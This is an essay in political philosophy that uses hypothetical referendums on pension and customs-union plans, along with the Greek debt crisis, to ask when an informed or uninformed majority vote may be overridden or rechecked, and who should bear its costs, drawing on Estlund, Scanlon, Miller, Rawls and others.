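People also want their choices to express something about themselves. Scanlon would rather choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she could pick one she liked better, because his choice shows what he knows and feels about her. Norlanders who have watched builders and nurses wear themselves out may want to give them an early rest even at this price, and their vote expresses that. The Westrians' vote expressed a wish to retire early, but not a willingness to pay for it.

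Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that rule by whoever is likeliest to decide correctly, even a very reliable AI, would give a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If self-government is valuable because it provides that opportunity, the Norlanders' sacrifice belongs on their record, for better or worse, while the Westrians did not knowingly sacrifice anything. This is a reason to leave Norland alone, but also to let the Westrians decide again rather than have someone else correct them.

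Overruling the Norlanders would also insult them. Scanlon observes that people resent paternalistic laws when they don't think their choice is foolish and the law treats them as less than competent merely for having different values. A court would treat the Norlanders this way if it told them early retirement wasn't worth a halved pension. Telling the Westrians about a forecast nobody had shown them implies nothing about their competence.

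Scanlon thinks a restriction for people's own good is likely to seem justified when the possible loss is very serious, people are badly placed to avoid it by choosing for themselves, the restriction takes away little of their chance to express themselves, and the mistake is so common that the law doesn't single out any group as inferior. Westria comes close to meeting all four conditions, while Norland indisputably meets only the first, the seriousness of the loss.

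But it does not follow that officials may cancel Westria's plan. Howard argues in *The labors of justice* that shutting people out of political decisions insults them by suggesting that creating a just society is none of their business, not by suggesting that they would choose badly, which may be true. He thinks everyone has a duty to help create a just society, including people likely to do it badly. If so, an official who cancelled the plan would insult the Westrians as much as the Norlanders. An official who gave them the forecast and asked them to vote again would not, because the decision would still be theirs.

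The Westrians never meant to halve their pensions, so they might also want somebody to stop them, as Mill's traveller would. But if they are like the Norlanders, they would have adopted the plan by 56% to 44% even after reading the forecast, and their ignorance did not change the result. They would want to be stopped only if they cared less than the Norlanders do about early retirement, or more about their income in old age.

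### Reasons to treat both votes alike

A Westrian whose pension has halved is no worse off than a Norlander in the same position. The plan also harms those who voted against it. In *The Bossy Majority*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) argues that experts who prevent a majority from imposing a tariff are less bossing the majority around than stopping it from bossing consumers around. Blocking the pension plan could likewise be said to protect the 44% who voted against it, equally in both countries. The outvoted Norlanders may even have the stronger complaint, because their neighbours knew what they were imposing.

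Jason Brennan would see a difference between an informed mistake and an ignorant one. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he holds that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised by competent people in a competent way. On this view, the outvoted Westrians can object to how the majority decided as well as to the result. But Brennan's remedy, restricting the vote to sufficiently competent citizens, would not have helped Westria, where even economics professors had never seen the forecast.

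In *Philosophy and Democracy*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) argues that the people have a claim to rule because they must obey the laws, not because of what they know. He concludes that they have a right to act wrongly, much as they have a right to act stupidly, so long as they don't single out particular people for special treatment or give up their future right to decide. He imagines two buttons on his desk, one for policy A and one for policy B, and argues that being sure A is right would not entitle him to press its button if the people had chosen B. An actuary with a button that cancelled the pension plan would likewise not be entitled to press it in either country.

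Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, likewise bases the authority of democratic laws on everyone's equal say in making them. Westrians had one vote each, as Norlanders did, but the officials who withheld the forecast had far more influence on the result than any voter. Equal votes therefore protect Westria's decision less than they seem to. If a vote's authority comes from equality, the Westrians have a good claim to vote again.

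Deciding who certifies that a people was ignorant is also a problem. In a real electorate, some voters resemble Clare, who never heard the economists' forecast, and others resemble Ben, who doubted it. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. An office that could cancel any vote it certified as ignorant could therefore cancel votes it merely disliked.

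In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) adds that obeying an expert helps people only if they can tell who the expert is. Suppose a voter judging alone would be right 60% of the time, a real expert 80% and a plausible impostor 30%. If the voter picks the real expert with probability *q*, deferring helps only when 0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) is more than 0.6, so *q* must be above 60%. Political authority also requires most citizens to settle on the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is very unlikely on moral questions, because people can judge an expert's moral record only by their own moral views, which differ.

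He makes an exception for technical experts who serve an aim that citizens have already chosen. If a democratic law requires people to limit the spread of a disease, they may have a duty to follow the chief scientist's instructions on how to do it. If Westrian law required the pension fund to stay solvent, an actuary might likewise have the authority to stop payments that would empty it. But she would be enforcing a decision the Westrians had made earlier, and they could repeal it.

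### Estlund on expertise and authority

In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy*, the philosopher David Estlund (2006) names the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. He replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that if knowing best were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he notes that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's skill.

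Estlund thinks that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He doubts that any ranking of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet this standard. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion when he compared economists with the public, but Estlund replied that educated people might share some other bias that nobody has discovered.

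Caplan, unpersuaded, says in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In *On Bosses*, Estlund (2006) agrees that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. He denies only that knowing best makes a boss legitimate, even if the boss is just a panel with a power of review.

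This part of Estlund's argument protects both countries equally. In both Norland and Westria, the actuaries know better than the voters, but that doesn't entitle them to cancel the plan. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, agrees that greater expertise need not bring greater authority, but objects that the argument doesn't block every case for rule by experts. One reason is that the available options may depend on who decides. For example, Westrians might accept higher contributions to rescue a plan they had chosen, but not one that actuaries had imposed on them.

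Estlund's account of why people should obey democratic decisions is less favourable to Westria. He compares a vote to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he is sure the jury was wrong, but the verdict binds him partly because trials tend to find the truth. If juries tossed coins, he would have little reason to respect their verdicts. Likewise, even mistaken democratic laws bind people, within limits, because democratic procedures do better than chance and reasonable people can see this.

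In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) describes a man who owes an unjustly high tax because parliament passed it after ample debate in which others heard and answered his objections. The outvoted Norlanders are in his position. In Westria, nobody could raise the most important objection, because nobody outside the pension office knew about it. Estlund also says that a system made up mostly of selfish, uninformed voters would lack the features on which he bases democratic authority.

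That claim is about whole systems, so one ignorant vote would not deprive Westria's democracy of its authority. Estlund also warns against inferring too much from what voters don't know. Parents do badly on quizzes about raising children but may still raise them well. His comparison with juries, however, suggests what to do about a single defective vote. When a jury has not heard a crucial witness, an appeal court can order a new trial, but that doesn't entitle the witness to decide the verdict. So Estlund's argument gives ignorant mistakes as much protection as informed ones against people who want to take over the decision, but not against a request to decide again.

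Estlund's phrase "within limits" matters for both countries. He assumes that the unjust tax leaves the man enough for a decent life. If the pension plan left old people destitute, it might exceed the limits of democratic authority, however well voters understood it.

### Whether knowledge makes the mistake worse

Ignorance usually counts as an excuse. We blame a nurse less for giving the wrong drug if the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle than if she knew what was in it, and Scanlon lists mistakes of fact among the familiar excuses. Unlike the Westrians, the Norlanders knew that they were leaving their children an empty pension fund. Someone might conclude that Norland's mistake deserves less protection than Westria's.

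This confuses blame with immunity from interference. Waldron argued in 1981 that people can have a right to do wrong, and Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on his article, explains how. A person is at liberty to do something if he has no duty not to do it, and he has a claim-right to do it if other people have a duty not to stop him. Either can exist without the other, so he can have a claim-right to do something he ought not to do.

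| | Others may not stop him | Others may stop him |
|---|---|---|
| He is to blame | He votes for a candidate out of spite | He burgles a house |
| He is not to blame | He votes carefully for a candidate who turns out badly | He sleepwalks towards an open window |

The Norlanders may be like the spiteful voter. Their children can condemn them for how they voted, but that does not entitle anyone to cancel their vote. The Westrians are more like the sleepwalker. Nobody blames him, and for the same reason nobody hesitates to take his arm. If anyone in Westria is to blame, it is the officials who withheld the forecast. The voters would share the blame if they had been told a forecast existed and had not bothered to read it.

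The plan's effect on children is a non-paternalistic reason to interfere, but it is equally strong in both countries. The voters' knowledge affects only which remedies might work. A warning could still change the Westrians' minds, but the Norlanders have already heard it, so anyone determined to save their pension fund would have to use force.

### A check and a fresh vote

These arguments suggest a middle position: nobody may override either people, but Westria's ignorance justifies a pause and a second vote. A court or panel would suspend the plan, the pension office would publish its forecast, and the Westrians would vote again after, say, three months. A simple majority would still be enough. If they adopted the plan again, the result would stand, because they would then be as informed as the Norlanders.

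Even if a second vote overrides nobody, an official should not order one for Norland only after seeing the first result. He would have nothing new to tell the Norlanders and would just be hoping for a different answer. A country could reasonably hold two votes on every major change, and Norland would have no complaint under that rule.

The panel would still have some power, because a new vote could change the result. The law should therefore allow only one check per decision, whether voters approved or rejected the plan. A panel that wrongly classed Norland as ignorant would then delay its decision by a few months and create some risk of a different result. If the panel could cancel plans outright, the same mistake would take the decision away from Norland.

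Ordinary citizens could do the checking. Walzer describes how Athenians who doubted the legitimacy of an assembly decision could appeal to a smaller group of citizens chosen by lot, who put the law on trial. The jurors claimed no special wisdom, so Estlund's question about bosses did not apply to them. Their verdict replaced the assembly's decision, but a Westrian jury should only be able to send the plan back to the voters. Howard's argument implies that the voters should set up such a jury themselves, since he thinks that departures from ordinary democratic decision-making should generally be made democratically and that citizens should be able to end them.

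The middle position won't satisfy anyone who cares only about the harm, because the Westrians may read the forecast and vote for the plan again, and their pensions will then halve. The position also depends on telling ignorance from disagreement, which is much harder in a country where half the voters have seen the forecast than in Norland or Westria. A jury could avoid some of this difficulty by asking about the officials' conduct, as the Swiss judges did, and not about each voter's knowledge.

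### When there is no time to inform anyone

Suppose the plan instead lets all workers withdraw their pension savings in cash from nine o'clock the next morning. At midnight, an official who has read the forecast realises that the fund will be empty within a week. She can't inform the whole country overnight, and nobody can recover the money once people have spent it. What she may do depends on which view is right.

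| What decides how much protection a vote gets | Norland, which knew | Westria, which did not |
|---|---|---|
| Whether voters were informed | Let the payments start | Stop them |
| Whether everyone had an equal vote | Let them start | Let them start |
| How much harm the plan does | Stop them | Stop them |
| How much the voters are to blame | Stop them | Let them start |
| The middle position | Let them start | Suspend them, publish the forecast and vote again |

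The view based on blame gives the least plausible answer, because under it the official would stop people who accepted the loss but not people who had no idea it was coming. The view based on equal votes is more consistent, but it would be hard to explain to a Westrian pensioner why nobody kept the counters closed for a few weeks.

The middle position allows the official to close them, just as Mill allows an officer to seize the traveller when there is no time to warn him. The Westrians lose three months but keep the choice. Howard presumes that such departures should be made democratically, except in moral emergencies, but a law that already specified who could suspend payments, and for how long, would leave less to the official's discretion.

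A pause isn't always possible. Suppose the Westrians have voted to accept a neighbouring country's offer to buy their pension fund, the offer expires at midnight, and the official has just discovered that the terms are ruinous. If she signs, they are bound, and if she doesn't, they lose the deal for good. Feinberg's rule would let her refuse on their behalf, but the middle position, as stated, would not.

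Whether she should sign depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on what informed Westrians would want. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that they would reject the deal. If signing against their informed wishes would do 10 units of harm, and refusing against their informed wishes would do 4, the expected harm is 6 from signing and 1.6 from refusing, so she should refuse. But if the deal matters so much to those who want it that losing it would do 20 units of harm, the expected harm from refusing is 8, and she should sign. Only the Westrians can say whether 4 or 20 is closer, and she has no time to ask them.

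She could justify refusing if the loss were grave and she were almost certain that informed voters would reject the deal. Mill required nearly the same certainty before anyone seized the traveller. A defender of the middle position should accept this exception and admit that it is an override, because the Westrians would never get their second vote.

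## Whether a warned people must bear the harm it chose

Nobody may cancel Norland's pension plan, because its voters knew that pensions would halve and adopted the plan anyway. But once pensions halve, many old people will be short of money, and the voters' right to choose the plan doesn't settle who, if anyone, should help them.

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the British political philosopher David Miller distinguishes between being to blame for a harm, having to bear its consequences, and having to put it right. A driver who scrapes a parked car while rushing a dying man to hospital isn't to blame and may even deserve praise, but he did the damage and owes the car's owner for it. Miller calls this outcome responsibility. The duty to put a harm right, which he calls remedial responsibility, often falls on whoever caused it. According to the Carnegie Council's review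 of the book, it can also fall on people who benefited, belong to the victim's community, or are able to help. If the driver had no money, the man whose life he saved might owe the owner something.

Norlanders could therefore have to live on half a pension even if they are blameless, and they could still have a claim to help if they chose foolishly. Miller thinks outcome responsibility often gives us a reason to leave a loss with the people who suffer it, but hunger or illness may be a stronger reason to help them.

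### Consent and the outvoted

According to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody wrongs a person who consents. A boxer who breaks his jaw in a fair fight can't sue his opponent, and a majority that knowingly chose a harmful policy can't complain that somebody wronged it. But consent removes only the complaint. Paramedics treat the boxer even if he knew the risks, and the majority's choice likewise doesn't rule out helping it when the policy does harm.

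The maxim does not apply to people who voted against the policy either. English judges have long distinguished knowing about a risk from consenting to it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a stone fell on a labourer who knew it was dangerous to drill rock while a crane swung stones over his head. The House of Lords held that his knowledge alone did not show that he had agreed to bear the risk. Outvoted citizens may have believed the warning more firmly than anyone, but they have an even better case than the labourer because they voted against the policy, while he carried on working.

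Some voters agreed to hold the referendum and so to accept its result, but others opposed holding it and voted only to limit the damage.

### Rawls's two societies

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls imagined two societies equal in wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more. The other is content as it is and prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the industrial society is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax it to benefit the pastoral one, because both peoples were free, responsible and able to make their own decisions. He was arguing against principles of global equality that would keep transferring money as long as one people was poorer than another.

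Rawls's leisured society resembles Ann, who would knowingly give up 5% of her income for something she values more. Rawls did not suppose that this society had made a mistake. He assumed that both societies had working institutions and could meet their members' basic needs. When a society can't do this, he thought, better-off peoples have a duty to assist it until it can, regardless of who is at fault. So his example supports leaving a people poorer than its neighbours, but not destitute.

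The obvious objection is that many members of the leisured society never chose leisure. If incomes in the industrial society grow two percentage points faster each year, they will be twice the leisured society's after about 35 years. By then, nobody there under 53 will have been old enough to vote on the original decision. A 30-year-old nurse will earn half as much as a nurse across the border because of a choice made before she was born. Rawls could reply that her generation was free to choose industry instead, but she has only one vote, and a change of policy would not quickly make up for 35 years of slower growth.

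Miller argues that nations inherit responsibilities along with benefits. Sanklecha (2016), in *David Miller on Inherited National Responsibility*, replies that either it makes no sense to say that people accept a national inheritance, or it makes sense only if "accept" means something that conflicts with an important intuition about responsibility. A child can't turn down a country the way an ordinary heir can turn down an estate whose debts exceed its assets. This seems a good reason to help the children, though not necessarily to make up everyone's lost income, just as we feed a gambler's children without paying back what he lost.

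### Who pays after a vote of 52 to 48

Suppose that Merland, a country of ten million people, votes on whether to leave a customs union immediately. Every ballot carries an independent budget office's forecast that, if Merland leaves, incomes will be 5% lower in five years and the country will owe its neighbours €3 billion in damages for leaving without the notice its treaty requires. Six million people vote, and 52% choose to leave. Both predictions come true. Real cases are rarely this clear (economists still dispute what Brexit cost), but a clear case makes it easier to compare theories.

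The fall in incomes affects people whether or not they deserve it, and nobody has to allocate it. The government does have to decide whom to tax for the damages, which come to €300 per inhabitant. If only the 3.12 million Yes voters paid, they would owe about €960 each, but the government can't identify them because the ballot was secret. Philosophers disagree about whether a government may make citizens pay for a decision they opposed.

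In the like-minded group model, one of Miller's two models of collective responsibility, everyone in a rampaging mob shares the cost of the damage, including people who only shouted or ran alongside, because they all contributed to something that was certain to do harm. This model fits Merland poorly because 48% of voters opposed the decision. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's Models and their Applicability to Nations*, argues that as groups get larger, what their members have in common becomes too vague to have caused the harm.

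Miller's cooperative practice model fits better. He imagines an employee-controlled firm whose members vote to keep a cheap manufacturing process that pollutes a river. Employees who wanted a cleaner process must also help pay for the clean-up, because they share the firm's income and had a fair chance to influence its decision. By the same reasoning, Merland's No voters must pay their share of the damages.

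Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, thinks that only individuals are responsible, and that a person who votes against a wrong owes no compensation for it. He imagines Wong, whose club votes every Sunday on how to spend the day. The members often end up in a bar, where a member named Lee regularly starts fights. Wong benefits from the club and has a fair say in it, but he is outvoted whenever he tries to expel Lee. Steinhoff thinks only Lee should compensate the people he hits.

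That is right about Wong, but the club never voted to start a fight, whereas Merland voted to do the thing that made it liable. Steinhoff has a stronger objection to Miller's claim that dissenters are bound by a vote and must therefore share its consequences. Miller makes an exception for results that are extremely offensive morally, so a dissenter would have to bear the consequences of a foolish decision but not of a monstrous one, although he opposed both in the same way.

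Anna Stilz bases the duty on democratic authorisation. In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), she argued that a state which protects its citizens' basic rights and gives them a voice acts in their name, even when they disagree with it. Citizens then have a duty to help repair the harm it does, without being to blame for it. On this account, Merland may tax its No voters, but nobody may reproach them for the vote. In the more recent *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?*, she questioned whether a democratic citizenry can be collectively culpable and preferred to look for personal culpability.

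The abstract of Avia Pasternak's *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) notes that when states pay for their wrongs, the burden falls even on citizens who protested or didn't know about them. Pasternak thinks this is justified if those citizens take part in their state intentionally and don't regard their membership as forced on them. In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (EUROPP, 2021), she cites surveys in which most citizens of democracies see their citizenship as an important part of their identity.

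A No voter who is proud to be a Merlander must therefore pay, but a separatist who obeys Merland's laws only under compulsion is exempt, even if he voted Yes to annoy the capital. This result is odd, and no tax office could apply it to individuals. A citizen might also have belonged willingly only on condition that Merland kept its treaties, and it seems wrong to treat her past loyalty as acceptance of a breach. *Citizenship as strict liability* (2022), a review of Pasternak's book, observes that her view would require changes to international legal practice. Pasternak (2021) accepts that making highly authoritarian states pay compensation unjustly burdens their ordinary citizens.

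Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Not in Their Name* (2019), denies that citizens are collectively culpable. She thinks the state consists of the government and its employees, about 300,000 people in Australia's case, and that an electorate is too loosely organised to be a moral agent. On her view, an individual voter is complicit only if his vote makes a difference. Leave won in Merland by 240,000 votes, so no single Yes voter made a difference. Culpability would fall on the officials who carried out the decision, in proportion to their roles. This account suits policies that governments devise themselves better than referendums, because the ministers who carried out Merland's decision may have campaigned against leaving. Even if no voter is culpable, the neighbours are still owed €3 billion.

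The best reason for taxing the No voters is that the neighbours have a right to the money, and few countries would sign treaties with a state whose citizens could opt out of paying whenever they lost a vote. Yes voters would also have had to share the costs if No had won. This reasoning holds even though the No voters didn't choose to leave, but it applies only to debts, so it doesn't justify refusing them help with their own losses.

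### What the warning adds

If nobody could have predicted Merland's losses, they would look more like bad luck. Steinhoff quotes Miller as saying that outcome responsibility depends on what we can reasonably expect of normal people, and we can't expect them to allow for costs that even experts missed. A forecast printed on the ballot makes the losses foreseeable for everyone who votes. The forecast makes less difference when the danger is already obvious, as it would be if Merland had paid similar damages ten years earlier.

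A warning can also take away an excuse. Rawls thought that the civilians of an aggressive dictatorship aren't responsible for its wars, partly because their rulers often keep them ignorant and feed them propaganda. Merlanders can't use that excuse, because they were given a forecast. If Eric Beerbohm is right in *In Our Name* that citizens have a "cognitive responsibility" to form and revise their beliefs about justice and the common good, they can't easily excuse themselves by saying they didn't read it. But people need an excuse only if they have done something wrong. A Yes voter who gave up 5% of his own income to have an independent trade policy doesn't owe himself an excuse, although he may owe one to the neighbours and the outvoted.

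A clear warning may even help the No voters, because the country could no longer plead ignorance. *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) argues that Stilz's account can cover only acts that are unjustified but excusable. If so, the warning could put Merland's breach of its treaty outside her account. Her argument would then give the government no reason to tax people who had opposed the breach.

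T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) explains better why warnings matter. In his example, city officials have to move some hazardous waste, so they fence off the site and warn residents to stay away. A man who goes to look out of curiosity gets hurt. Scanlon thinks the man can't complain, because the officials had done enough to protect him by giving him a good opportunity to avoid the danger. This explanation doesn't depend on the man having given up his rights by choosing to go.

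Merland's electorate could likewise have avoided the harm by voting No, so the majority has no complaint against the budget office. But an individual No voter could not protect himself the way the residents could by staying at home. He did what the warning gave him reason to do and is still 5% poorer, so the warning weakens his claim to help much less than it weakens a Yes voter's.

A badly delivered warning doesn't weaken anyone's claim. If the forecast had appeared on page 40 of a report published the night before the vote, its writer could later have proved that he had warned people, but the warning would not have protected them.

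### One true warning among many false ones

Suppose 10 out of every 100 proposals would cause a serious loss, and the budget office warns about all 100. A voter who hears its warning learns nothing, because the chance of a loss is still 10%. If the loss is 5% of his income, he should expect to lose 0.5% of his income, so he can sensibly vote for a proposal that is worth 1% of it to him. If the proposal turns out to be one of the ten harmful ones, it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring the office. But he did accept a 10% risk, so he has some outcome responsibility, as he would after losing a reasonable bet.

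A more selective office might warn about the ten harmful proposals and only ten of the harmless ones. A proposal it warned about would then have a 50% chance of causing a loss, and the same voter would expect to lose 2.5%. If he voted Yes anyway, he could hardly say he had no reason to expect the loss.

In a real campaign, voters may hear warnings from a careful office and from nine pressure groups that warn about everything. The groups' false alarms don't excuse voters from listening to the office if they can easily look up its record. If they can't, the pressure groups share responsibility for the harm, because they made the true warning hard to recognise. People tend to remember the warning that came true and forget the others, so anyone who wants to hold a people responsible for harm it was warned about should collect everything its voters heard at the time.

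### Refusing help, and the Greek debt crisis

Rawls suggested that a people unhappy with its wealth could save more or borrow from other peoples. By spring 2010, the Greek government could no longer borrow from private lenders at a rate it could afford. The other countries using the euro and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion in return for spending cuts, tax rises and other reforms.

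Other European countries had serious reasons to refuse Greece a loan. Under European treaties, member states were not liable for one another's debts, and Greek voters had repeatedly elected governments that borrowed heavily. If other countries always paid, governments would have less reason to be careful. Some of the lenders were also poorer than Greece. Slovakia refused to contribute to the first loan, and its politicians asked why Slovaks should rescue people better off than themselves.

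But Greek voters had no clear warning before they ran up the debt. In October 2009, a new government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, roughly double the previous government's figure. Until then, voters had relied on false official statistics, so they were closer to the Westrians, whose pension office hid its forecast, than to the Norlanders. Foreign banks were better able to check the figures and had lent cheaply anyway. Much of the rescue money went to repay existing creditors, so refusing the rescue would have hurt some of those creditors as well as the Greeks.

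Greek voters received a much louder warning in 2015. Before the 5 July referendum on their creditors' terms for more help, several European leaders said that a No could mean leaving the euro. About 61% voted No. If those voters had understood and accepted that risk, their creditors might seem entitled to take them at their word.

However, the creditors partly controlled the harm they were predicting, which made the warning partly a threat. A week before the vote, the European Central Bank declined to increase emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government then closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Voters also had reason to doubt the creditors' forecasts. The IMF had expected Greek output to fall by about 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but it fell by about 17%. Polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so many No voters were asking for a better offer,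 not accepting an exit.

Eight days after the 2015 referendum, the Greek government accepted conditions at least as strict as those voters had rejected, in return for up to €86 billion in loans. The creditors could reasonably refuse to lend without conditions, since the money belonged to their taxpayers. Refusing to lend at all because Greeks had been warned is harder to defend, since the loudest warning came after most of the damage and partly from people who could decide whether it came true.

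Outsiders have a better case for refusing to make up Merland's lost income. Its voters knew about the loss when they chose it, the country can still run its schools and hospitals, and the neighbours did not cause the loss. Outsiders should say before the vote that they won't compensate Merland, so that nobody votes Yes in the hope of a rescue. If the loss later becomes so severe that the hospitals run out of medicine, that announcement no longer justifies refusing to help. A sick child in Merland did not vote, and no warning could have enabled her to avoid the harm.
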